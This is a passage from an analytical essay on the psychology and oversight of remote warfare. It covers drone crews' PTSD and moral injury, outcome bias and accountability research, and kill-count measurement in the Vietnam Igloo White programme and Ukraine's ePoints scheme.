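The US Army's figures look more reassuring. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 operated drones. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 per cent of the operators and 6.87 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences such as age and time since combat, the operators' risk was still 34 per cent lower. But they were 35 per cent less likely to have taken the standard screening questionnaire, and among soldiers who did take it, operators' adjusted scores were not reliably different. Some of the gap may therefore come from doctors checking operators for PTSD less often. Army operators also do mostly reconnaissance, so many of them never fire at anyone.

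Smaller studies abroad found no sign of widespread mental illness. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress symptoms* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) tested 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes, and found average depression and anxiety scores well below the threshold for a diagnosis. *Mental Health in Australian Defence Force Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators in Afghanistan* (Wallace, Moss and colleagues, 2021) found slightly lower rates of serious distress and PTSD symptoms among operators than among other Australians who had deployed to the region.

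The result most relevant to moral distance comes from *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), a survey of 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), 6.15 per cent met the criteria for PTSD. Those who had seen more incidents in which bystanders died, or who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death, were more likely to meet them. At least some crew members therefore felt responsible for deaths that happened thousands of miles away. The survey cannot show whether the sense of responsibility came before the PTSD, because people who are already ill may also blame themselves more.

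Better data may come from a Pentagon study of PTSD, depression, burnout and moral injury among drone operators and analysts. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the final draft of the annual US defence bill required the study, and by January 2026, according to Army Times, it was mandatory.

### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting harm to people who believe they have betrayed their own moral standards. It can overlap with PTSD but does not require having been in danger. Brandon Bryant, an American sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, told an interviewer, "I really have no fear. It's more like I've had a soul-crushing experience." When another interviewer asked whether he had PTSD, he said his trouble was more moral injury. Enemark worries that a purely medical diagnosis can hide a person's moral judgement of their own actions by treating it as a symptom.

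Enemark argues that drone crews may be especially exposed because they run no physical risk, move between killing and family life every day, and see the victim on camera as a person. The lack of risk matters because a soldier under fire can say it was kill or be killed. Blair and House suggest that a drone crew instead has to justify killing by the lives it saves, which is straightforward when friendly troops are under attack and harder when the target is a financier or a propagandist.

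The justification can also fail. An intelligence coordinator whom Lee calls Jamie joined the Reaper force to protect soldiers on the ground. In his first strike, his crew followed the rules and hit a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives, but several civilians also died. The crew stayed for hours and watched people remove the bodies. Another of Lee's interviewees, a sensor operator called Jake, hated having killed people but also hated that "I seem to be able to live with it now".

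In Bandura's terms, people who condemn themselves like this have not morally disengaged, or at least not permanently. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Lee notes that researchers have no agreed definition of moral injury, and Enemark set out to draw attention to the risk rather than measure it. Air Force Research Laboratory slides from June 2026 (MHSRS, 2026) present a model in which watching combat at second hand contributes to moral injury among drone personnel, and support from other people reduces it.

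### Whether distress makes crews hold back

A person can fire without hesitating and suffer for it afterwards. Blair and House describe a pilot, himself a father, who waited for hours until a man had walked far enough from his child to be hit without harming the child. The pilot sympathised with the family, but he still fired. The missile killed the man, and the child came back and began putting the pieces of his father together. The pilot asked for someone to relieve him.

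Direct evidence about restraint is scarce. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer, interviewed drone crews for a year-long study. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about 74 per cent had an emotional reaction to their first strike, whatever their previous job. C4ISRNET (2015) reports that Campo found 22 cases in which crews had permission to fire but did not, because they thought the situation did not call for it or too many others would be harmed. Operators can therefore act as a check on an order, but showing that drone crews are more restrained than anyone else would require the number of authorised strikes and a comparable count for crews of other aircraft.

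Lee reports that, depending on the rules and on who is nearby, a British crew might fire only once for every five or six times it begins seeking permission. That ratio suggests a cautious system, but it does not show how often the crew's reluctance, a lawyer's objection or a target going indoors prevented a strike. Two of Lee's interviewees reached a point where they could no longer kill, even when the target was a confirmed enemy fighter and the strike was lawful. By contrast, an experienced crew member described being "absolutely cold" while striking someone.

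Knowing a target well can make killing him easier for drone crews to bear. Blair and House concluded from their work with crews, without measuring it, that when crews learned a man had tortured hostages or murdered aid workers, knowing him better made the strike less traumatic because they became convinced he had to be stopped. They had expected crews to suffer more the better they knew a target, and they think this is true for ordinary enemy soldiers. If they are right, watching a target on camera gives crews more to judge him by but doesn't always incline them to mercy, and what they conclude depends partly on whether the intelligence about him is correct.

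The evidence from drone crews therefore counts heavily against the claim that physical distance always produces psychological distance. It is much less useful for judging whether drones lead to more killing, because that also depends on how many strikes officials order.

### Who sees the victim and who decides

The decision to authorise a strike usually comes from well above the aircrew, who may or may not agree with it (Blair and House). Lee reports that the authorising officer, intelligence analysts and commanders, including those in a headquarters in Qatar, may watch the same live video as the crew. But a commander who joins only for the strike sees the target clearly without the weeks of watching that made the target a familiar person to the crew.

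A strike that a sensor operator remembers for years may reach the minister who approves the programme, or the legislator who funds it, as one more enemy killed in a monthly total. Ministers and legislators have far more power than the operator to reduce the number of deaths, but they are much less often prompted to feel responsible for any one of them.

There is very little evidence about how such officials respond. The health surveys sampled crews, and the most senior officers in Lee's interviews were wing commanders, a rank that typically commands a squadron. The new American study covers troops and Defense Department civilians who use or support drones in combat, but not the politicians who vote for the drones. Neither the crews' distress nor its absence from official speeches shows what ministers feel.

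Lee recounts that in February 1942 an official directive ordered Britain's Bomber Command to focus on "the morale of the enemy civilian population", without mentioning that this meant burning people's homes. In October 1943 Arthur Harris, who led the bombing, urged the Air Ministry to stop publicly denying that its aim was to destroy German cities and their inhabitants. Lee thinks such language distanced political leaders, commanders, crews and the public from the killing. That may be true, but the ministry may also have understood what it was doing and wanted to hide it from voters. Harris described the policy bluntly and still carried it out, so plain language did not guarantee restraint.

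Officials also have a political incentive to favour drones, even if they care deeply about foreign civilians. Enemark quotes Dennis Blair, a former US intelligence chief, calling drone strikes "politically advantageous" because no Americans die in them.

### When software does the watching

A drone crew grows closer to its victims only when a person watches the screen for a long time. Coeckelbergh hoped for this closeness only with drones that have human pilots and observers. Software that watches and selects targets can remove much of that contact, even if a person still approves the targets.

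*Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a November 2026 review by Anthony Longo of Tilburg University, considers one person supervising a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. The operator no longer follows one camera, because software combines the video, radar and heat readings, scores what it finds and ranks it for display. A person on the ground may appear as a heat signature or a classified anomaly, or fade into the background. In Blair and House's terms, the drones may see more clearly and for longer than any crew could, but an operator with many people to follow sees each of them only briefly and through a label.

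Longo warns of "moral deskilling". People learn judgement by working through difficult cases, and lose it if software handles those cases and they only confirm its answers. An operator who has lost that judgement may not notice when something is wrong, and so may not decline to fire as Campo's crews did in those 22 cases. When a strike goes badly, an inquiry may still blame the operator as the person nearest the system, a position scholars call the "moral crumple zone".

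Longo does not expect automation to spare operators from moral injury. Displays that combine several sensors can make operators feel closer to the people they observe but give them no direct way to help. Constant data can exaggerate their sense of control, and when sensors fail or reports conflict, they may feel most helpless just when they most need to act. They may also feel remorse for a death even when no rule was broken and nobody holds them responsible. His recommendations include displays that show uncertainty and conflicting data instead of a single score, and records of the operator's reasons at the time as well as the outcome.

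These are reasoned predictions, since Longo reviewed existing literature, mostly with disaster response in mind, and collected no new data on people who use swarms to kill. A swarm probably brings its operator closer to the people below when there are few of them and further away when there are many, because one person cannot watch dozens of people for weeks. An operator with that many to follow would, like the minister, know the people under attack mainly through a summary that someone else designed.

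## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

A minister or legislator has to judge from a summary of results whether a commander or programme manager decided well. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement using invented operations, card games and space missions, and have found that people often mistake good luck for good thinking.

### The bypass operation

A sensible decision made under uncertainty can still turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people keep this in mind when they judge others' decisions. They gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a list of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides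 to operate, and the operation succeeds. Another case in the list was identical except that the man died.

The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision. They already knew the odds, so whether the patient lived or died gave them no further information about how well the physician had decided. Even so, across seven matched pairs of cases, they rated the decisions that ended well 0.70 points higher on average. Seeing both versions of a case probably shrank the gap, since many students said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

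Twenty students are too few to measure the size of the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publishing their analysis plan. Each person saw only one version, much as a real evaluator sees only what happened. Both studies also included versions in which the patient made the decision instead of the physician.

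| Study and decision-maker | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect in the newer study was large (Cohen's d = 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients). The average rating stayed above zero even after a failed operation, so people did not generally call the decision wrong, but they rated it much lower than after a successful one. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that judged the decision without learning the outcome, so they could not tell whether success improves a decision-maker's reputation, failure damages it, or both. They also used a single medical scenario.

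Participants in the two studies differed on whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students, and seven said outcomes should not count but showed the bias anyway. In the 2023 study only 44 people took that view, and they too rated successes higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others thought that an evaluator should consider the outcome, so they were following their own standard. A warning about outcome bias might change some of their minds, but the people who already agreed with the warning were still biased. Aiyer and colleagues cite more encouraging research in which evaluators showed less bias after researchers drew their attention to what the decision-maker had intended.

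The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, or had operated badly. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out with further experiments, one of which used playing cards. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks for them both. A red card won each of them $20 and a black card won nothing. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a "mystery" deck of unknown proportions.

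In one version the classmate drew from the mystery deck, won, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. The switch was a mistake, because the winning red card was evidence that the mystery deck contained a lot of red. In another version the classmate lost with the mystery deck, sensibly switched, and lost again. After the two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of each group did not change their minds, but those who did mostly favoured the worse decision-maker. A ministry that awards its next contract to whoever had the best results last time could do the same.

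These experiments gave evaluators all the relevant facts, which a non-technical overseer hardly ever has. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, or when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. A legislator who thinks less of a targeting system after it hits a bus is therefore reasoning soundly, though Baron and Hershey suspect that people give outcomes too much weight even in these cases. Bad decisions that happen to turn out well are harder to catch because, as Baron and Hershey observe, governments don't usually set up inquiries into successful policies.

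### Missions saved by luck

A near miss is an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. If an automated gun locks on to a farmer and then jams, the monthly figures will show no civilian deaths, just as they would if the gun had correctly ignored him.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and gave the one who failed a different rating. Even the participants who worked in the space industry apparently did not discount the luck involved.

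In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss went on to choose a riskier option than people who did not. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it was smaller than it seemed, which could justify the riskier choice, but the participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from mental association and the estimate from following rules. If they are right about the pattern, asking officials for a failure rate will not reveal complacency, because officials may quote the same number as last year and still approve a more dangerous use.

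The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later dangers when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Organisations can influence that interpretation. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies recorded on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. The agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. These records cannot prove that the leaders' emphasis caused the difference.

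Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on research by Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen, who found that airlines do learn from near misses, though not as much as they could. Alan MacCormack of Harvard Business School recommends reviewing every project after it ends, including the successful ones, to look for mistakes that could have made it fail. A weapons programme that followed this advice would investigate the gun that jammed as thoroughly as if it had fired.

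### Answering for results or for procedure

An overseer who asks only about results may also change how the people below make decisions. Researchers have compared outcome accountability, where people expect to answer for their results, with process accountability, where people expect to answer for how they reached them. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews these experiments. Typically, both groups do the same judgement task. The researchers tell the process group that an interviewer will ask how they made their decisions. They tell the outcome group that its answers will be compared with those of a statistical model or an expert, and they often pay a bonus for accuracy.

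The process groups usually did better. They were less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, gave more realistic probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) reports a similar result from an eye-tracking experiment, in which focusing on process led to better funding decisions than focusing on outcomes.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability consistently helped with fairly simple tasks, but not with complex ones, in which people had to consider the clues in combination. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit from process accountability. Deciding whether a group of men with a truck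 is a militia or a road crew is probably closer to the complex tasks, because what the truck indicates depends on the rest of the scene.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to real organisations. Participants seldom knew what the interviewer would regard as a good procedure, so their safest course was to think carefully and consider every side. Ministry staff usually know which steps their superiors expect and can complete them without much thought. The interview may also have made participants feel respected in a way that a cash bonus did not, which could explain some of their better performance.

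Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to groups in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and revise their answers. Some were accountable for their accuracy, some for how well they followed a set of guidelines, some for both and some for neither. One guideline was to look up how often similar events had happened. The group accountable only for accuracy received the same guidelines.

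People who were held accountable forecast better than people who were not. The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and its lead grew over the ten months. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people who answer only for results can try different methods and keep those that work. They also cite a flight-simulator experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed. Chang and colleagues concede that different guidelines might have helped the process group more.

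The process group shared its knowledge better. Its members had to explain their reasoning, and other forecasters who read the explanations became more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both accuracy and process fell in between, forecasting better than the process group and sharing knowledge better than the outcome group. Non-technical overseers depend on other people's explanations, so a programme that rewards only results may produce a better weapon but leave nobody able to tell them why it works.

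Outcome accountability therefore seems to work better when conditions keep changing, nobody knows the best method in advance, and people get enough feedback to learn from. War changes at least as quickly as world politics, but the forecasters could check their answers to many questions against clear outcomes that they could not influence. A weapons programme has fewer clear outcomes to learn from, and its own staff often write the assessments.

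### The case for judging by results

Overseers without technical training have a strong practical reason to judge by results. A contractor can write persuasive accounts of its design reviews, and a legislator has little means of telling whether the reviews were sound. The contractor will find it much harder to explain away a missile that misses its target in front of independent observers.

Judging by results also leaves experts free to choose their methods. An engineer who must follow an approved procedure may keep using a sensor that the enemy has learned to fool. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, describe how people can err when conditions change, either by sticking too closely to the rules or by straying too far from them. A rigid review process guards mainly against straying.

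Critics of process accountability, whose arguments Patil, Vieider and Tetlock summarise, say that it easily turns into a ritual in which employees follow the accepted steps and then cite them as an excuse when things go wrong. A signed legal review or a completed test plan proves that somebody did the paperwork, but the weapon may still be unsafe.

Defenders of process accountability reply that judging by results rewards and punishes people for luck. Freedom over methods also carries risks. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated far more when they could set a machine a goal than when they had to write its rules. It makes sense to let engineers choose between two sensors that are equally safe for civilians, but it is much riskier to let a targeting unit decide how sure it must be that a man is a fighter, because that choice determines who dies.

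Overseers may choose between the two approaches based on trust rather than the merits of each approach. According to Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, people tend to want strict accountability for results from those they distrust and accountability for process from those they trust. A legislator who admires the armed forces may accept a description of their procedures, while a critic would demand the casualty figures.

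### When results are enough

An overseer can reasonably rely on outcome evidence alone if four conditions hold. They follow from the research above, but nobody has tested them as a set.

Someone independent has to measure the results. The forecasters in the tournament could not decide for themselves whether North Korea had tested a missile, but a unit that reports its own hits has no such check. An overseer can usually judge whether the measurement was independent without technical help, by asking who did the counting and what they stood to lose from a bad figure.

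Failures have to be frequent enough to appear in the record. If 8 per cent of a surgeon's patients die, a run of ten operations will still include no deaths about 40 per cent of the time. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, warns that when only successes and failures are counted, a programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that had a single unusual failure. Adding near misses to the record helps if staff recognise them and feel able to report them.

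Test results are also only a reliable guide if future use resembles the test. A red card from the mystery deck is evidence only about that deck, and a new form of camouflage, a move from desert to city or a software update may amount to switching decks. Overseers can ask what has changed since the test, but they will often need an expert to judge whether the change matters. In those cases they need process evidence to decide how far to trust the outcome evidence.

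The measure has to capture what the overseer cares about. Survival was an obvious measure of success in the bypass case because the patient wanted to live. A weapon's hit rate is how often it struck what it was aimed at, whether that was a soldier or a farmer. Legislators don't need technical training to understand the difference, but they do have to ask what is being measured.

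## Kill counts in the Vietnam sensor programme and Ukraine's drone units

During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used sensors and computers to hunt trucks in Laos, and it sometimes claimed to have destroyed more trucks than one of its own generals believed the enemy had. Ukraine now gives its drone units points for filmed strikes, and the units can exchange these points for more drones. In both cases, officials far from the front have judged a programme largely by how much it destroyed. Ukraine's count rests on much better evidence than the unreliable American one, but the points also influence which targets units choose to attack.

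### From sensor to bomb

By 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam. A group of university scientists called the Jasons proposed a barrier of mines and sensors instead, to stop men and supplies reaching South Vietnam. One part survived as Operation Igloo White, which covered the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and paths through southern Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes a network of some 20,000 sensors, most of them dropped from aircraft. Some hung in the trees and picked up the sound of engines and voices, while others stuck in the ground like darts and detected vibrations. Aircraft circled day and night to relay the signals to two IBM computers at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand.

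In *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, Nalty (2005) explains how Commando Bolt, the most automated kind of strike, worked. A convoy drives at night past a row of sensors about 660 feet apart. An intelligence officer at Nakhon Phanom sees the sensors register one after another on a console and estimates the convoy's direction, speed and size from their order and timing. The computer works out when the trucks will reach one of several points on the road that staff have chosen in advance. A second officer, usually an experienced fighter pilot, radios the place and time in code to a jet. Its crew enter them into an onboard computer, which gives the course, height and speed needed for the bombs to go off just as the trucks pass.

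Igloo White was an early decision-support system. People made every decision, but an Air Force crew could bomb a convoy that nobody had seen. A general told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck precisely, so aircraft scattered weapons over the whole area where the trucks should be. Wind, thunder and frogs also caused false alarms in the ground sensors. Colonel Lee Burcham, who ran targeting at Nakhon Phanom early on, recalled that voices on a tape might belong to airmen in Thailand or to the Saigon police, picked up through radio interference. Someone had to interpret the tape before anybody ordered an attack.

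Analysts credited the main Commando Bolt teams with destroying or damaging 888 trucks in 1,848 attacks during the 1969–70 dry season. Major General Alton Slay, who later ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, the command responsible for the bombing, doubted that anyone could prove they had killed "a single truck". The following year, the AC-130 gunship, a slow aircraft that mostly found targets with its own sensors, accounted for about 60 per cent of the trucks claimed.

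### From burning trucks to tons of supplies

Americans could not count wrecks on the ground along the trail. Aircrews reported what they saw, usually at night, and the Seventh Air Force's analysts in Saigon converted their reports into estimates of the tons of supplies destroyed. In the first dry season they counted 2.09 tons for every truck destroyed and 0.52 tons for every truck damaged. The next year they counted one ton for a truck heading south and nothing for one heading north, which they assumed was empty. When a bomb set off a second explosion in a supply dump, they counted 750 pounds of supplies, which they raised to 1,000 pounds in late March 1970.

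These rules produced exact totals. According to the Seventh Air Force, 66,196 tons of supplies started down the trail in the 1969–70 season. Air attacks destroyed 31,954 tons, the North Vietnamese used up 15,266 tons on the way, and 18,976 tons, or 28.6 per cent, reached the forces in the South. Yet crews could see no result from 35 per cent of their attacks on supply dumps and truck parks. The analysts also found, partway through, that they had underestimated the incoming supplies by 38 per cent. They corrected the error, but an interagency group of officials in Washington argued that such a large correction put the whole method in doubt.

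The estimate of people killed was even weaker. For the first campaign, the analysts assumed that 5 per cent of the soldiers travelling down the trail had died. They added deaths among drivers, gunners and porters, which they calculated from the number and type of bombs dropped on each kind of target. This gave a total of 20,723 dead, almost none of whom any American had seen. Nalty calls the method "metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the Air Force soon abandoned it.

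The truck claims were at least based on what crews had seen. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews claimed a truck only if it exploded or burned. But the North Vietnamese put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that gunfire would set them alight, and from the air this looked like a fresh kill. When AC-130 crews tried to document their claims on videotape, interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. The unconfirmed hits weren't necessarily false, because fires and explosions often blinded the cameras.

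### How far other officials discounted the claims

In April 1971 the staff of a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee wrote that most US officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the truck claims by about 30 per cent. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that cut them by 75 per cent. The table applies both discounts to the season totals from Air & Space Forces Magazine.

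| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Policymakers could draw very different conclusions from a range of 5,000 to 14,000. The discounts were little better founded than the claims, since nobody had based them on a count of wrecks, and the magazine calls the larger discount arbitrary.

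Comparing the claims with the size of the enemy's truck fleet was more informative. Nalty reports that North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. General William Momyer, a former head of the Seventh Air Force, said the claims were at times twice the number of trucks the enemy had. Some of the excess may have been innocent, because mechanics could repair a damaged truck and another crew could then hit it again. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark partly defends the claims because he found that they roughly match the number of trucks North Vietnam imported over the war. But Nalty points out that North Vietnam may have placed its large 1971 orders for the March 1972 invasion of the South, rather than to replace losses.

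Senior officials were drawing bold conclusions from truck kills before the main campaign began. The CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* examined the American ambassador's prediction that more than 600 trucks would be destroyed that month and that, at this rate, the trail would have none left by the end of the year. Pilots reported destroying 531. During the next rainy season, analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that up to 872 trucks were working in southern Laos.

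Even an accurate count of destroyed trucks would not have shown whether the bombing was achieving its aim, which was to keep supplies out of South Vietnam. General David Jones, a former vice commander of the Seventh Air Force, said that "we could have been 100 percent successful and killed zero trucks". Sceptics in Washington believed the forces in the South needed only ten to fifteen truckloads a day, which would get through almost regardless of how many trucks were destroyed. The CIA called the Air Force's tallies a "numbers game" and thought officials should judge the bombing by how well the enemy could still fight. Truck counts also could not reveal gaps in sensor coverage. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came down the trail undetected, and an Air Force analyst later concluded that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about.

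In 1969 Henry Kissinger, the new national security adviser, sent officials 29 questions about the war, including whether the bombing in Laos was working. The CIA, the State Department and the defence secretary's office were pessimistic, while the military commanders were optimistic. Kissinger accepted the commanders' view, which suited the administration's plan to use air power to protect the withdrawal of American troops. He could not have settled the dispute himself, but he had heard both sides, so his choice gives only limited support to the idea that overseers go wrong because they see only results.

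### What the Senate asked

Congress learned about the programme late. In a July 1970 speech, Senator William Proxmire complained that the military had spent as much as $2 billion on the "automated battlefield" without asking Congress for specific authorisation (Congressional Record, 1970). He asked what it cost, whether it would draw the United States into more guerrilla wars, whether the government might use the sensors to spy on people at home, and what it had achieved in Southeast Asia. Senators Howard Cannon, Barry Goldwater and Daniel Inouye held closed hearings on 18, 19 and 24 November, which were the basis of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971).

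GAO, Congress's audit office, could answer the question about cost. It put spending on sensors and surveillance at $1.4 billion for the fiscal years 1967 to 1970. The questions about future wars and privacy called for political judgement more than technical knowledge. Only the question about achievements depended on the kill counts, which the senators could not check independently. The counts came from the organisation whose performance they measured, and few outsiders could visit the area they covered. The published totals also did not separate trucks found by the sensors from trucks found by aircrews themselves, so even a correct total would not have shown whether the sensors were worth buying.

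The Air Force played one Senate committee a recording from the Ho Chi Minh Trail, in which a work crew chops down a tree to reach a sensor and the tree falls on them. The senators could hear the men screaming, which few people who oversee a weapon ever do. The recording showed that the microphones worked, but not that the kill counts were accurate.

The most useful check came from the Foreign Relations staff and required no engineering knowledge. They compared the Air Force's claimed truck kills for the year with the American embassy's estimate of the total number of trucks in North Vietnam, and found that the claims were much higher. The embassy's estimate may have been wrong, but after that comparison nobody could accept the Air Force's claims without question.

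### Points for filmed strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, usually called ePoints, began in 2024. A unit submits video of a strike, and if officials accept it, the unit receives points that depend on the target. The unit can spend these points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in Brave1 Market, an online government marketplace. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. In one case, footage from the attacking drone showed a Russian soldier just before it reached him, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body.

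This video evidence is far better than a flash under a jungle canopy. But it doesn't fully meet the condition of independent measurement, because the defence ministry runs the scheme, announces the totals and has a team working on video verification. The Post could not independently verify the brigade's videos.

The ministry keeps the current values secret, so the known ones come from officials' remarks and press reports. Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* cites a report in The Times that gives 12 points for killing a soldier and eight for wounding one. An enemy drone pilot is worth twice as much as an infantryman. Khomenko's *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators*, published in the scheme's early days, includes an illustration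 in which a burning tank earns 40 points.

The military leadership sets the point values, according to The Lowdown Blog (2026), which reposted an article from The Telegraph. In autumn 2025 officials doubled the reward for killing or seriously wounding a soldier. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the government agency Brave1, told the Post that Russian forces had pulled their vehicles back from the front and were sending small groups of infantry forward. *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, announces that snipers, army aircraft and the mobile teams that shoot down drones can now earn points too. *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (hi-tech.ua, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the ministry was also planning to award more points for hits further behind Russian lines.

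None of these announcements includes a reward specifically for automated targeting. The ministry has added a multiplier for "innovative use" of uncrewed systems, and a drone that picks out targets by itself might qualify.

### What the totals show

For 2025 the ministry reported 820,000 targets hit and 240,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026) described the 240,000 as "confirmed kills", which made the death toll seem much higher than the ministry had claimed. The scheme distinguishes between killing and wounding when it awards points, but the published totals combine them. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst at the Finnish organisation Black Bird Group, told the Post that it is also unclear how many of the wounded later return to the fighting.

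In March 2026, the figures were over 35,300 soldiers and over 151,200 targets, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). Fedorov credited the higher reward for soldiers, saying that "it paid off". He may be right, since the total for soldiers and other targets had already risen sharply in December, soon after the reward went up. But the Post notes that Russian losses usually rise in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in, and that Russia was sending masses of troops forward. *War Games* (Shuster, 2025) also reports that the scheme has doubled the kill count of drone units. Measuring how much of that increase the points caused would require comparing similar units with and without them, which is difficult now that about 95 per cent of drone units have joined (Censor.NET, *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*, 2026).

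The rewards are large enough to influence a commander. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that National Guard units had accumulated more than 1.7 million points by November 2026, worth $195 million. That is about $115 a point. If killing an infantryman still earned 12 points, each such kill earned the unit nearly $1,400 worth of equipment.

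### When the count becomes the target

People who know they are judged by a number tend to change what they do to raise it, which makes the number a worse measure of what it was meant to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In Vietnam, this pressure seems to have affected the reporting. One commander suspected that the airborne observers who directed strikes were reporting what their superiors wanted to hear. Ukraine's video rules make false claims harder, so units that want more points have to hit more of the targets that earn them.

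The scheme is partly meant to let the ministry shift the efforts of hundreds of units by changing one value, without ordering any of them to do anything. The risk is that the values are wrong for a particular stretch of front, or for the war as a whole. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Post that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. The scheme at first rewarded only drone strikes, and the ministry later added reconnaissance and missions with ground robots, which suggests that the original list left out useful work. A points table can also award more points for capturing a soldier than for killing one, giving a unit a reason to accept a surrender. Competition may also waste effort. *Exchange of e-points for drones*, a Censor.NET page, advertises a video of two pilots from the same unit racing each other to attack Russian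 soldiers.

The moral objection to the scheme is that it turns killing into scoring. Khomenko writes that its designers modelled it on video games, and units appear on a leaderboard. In Bandura's terms, "12 points" is a harmless-sounding label for a man's death. Yet the drone pilots are much less distant from their victims than the officers at Nakhon Phanom were, because the pilots often see a man's face just before they kill him. There is no good evidence that the points have made them feel less about killing.

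The labels may matter more for the officials above them. Fedorov calls the scheme a foundation for "the mathematics of war", and Ukraine's stated goal is 50,000 Russian losses a month. Setting that goal resembles setting the dial in the die-roll experiments, because officials choose a quantity and leave others to work out how to reach it. An important difference is that wanting more Russian soldiers out of action is not in itself wrongdoing, since enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets and Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion.

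Ukrainian officials defend the scheme mainly by arguing that drones are scarce. UNITED24 Media, a government outlet, argues that the points direct drones to the most effective units, which no longer have to raise money from the public. Lieutenant Colonel Denys Poliachenko of Ukraine's 7th Corps told The Times that his troops can see they are both defending the country and earning equipment. A drone commander known as Condor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Russians outnumber his side and that only technology allows it to win.

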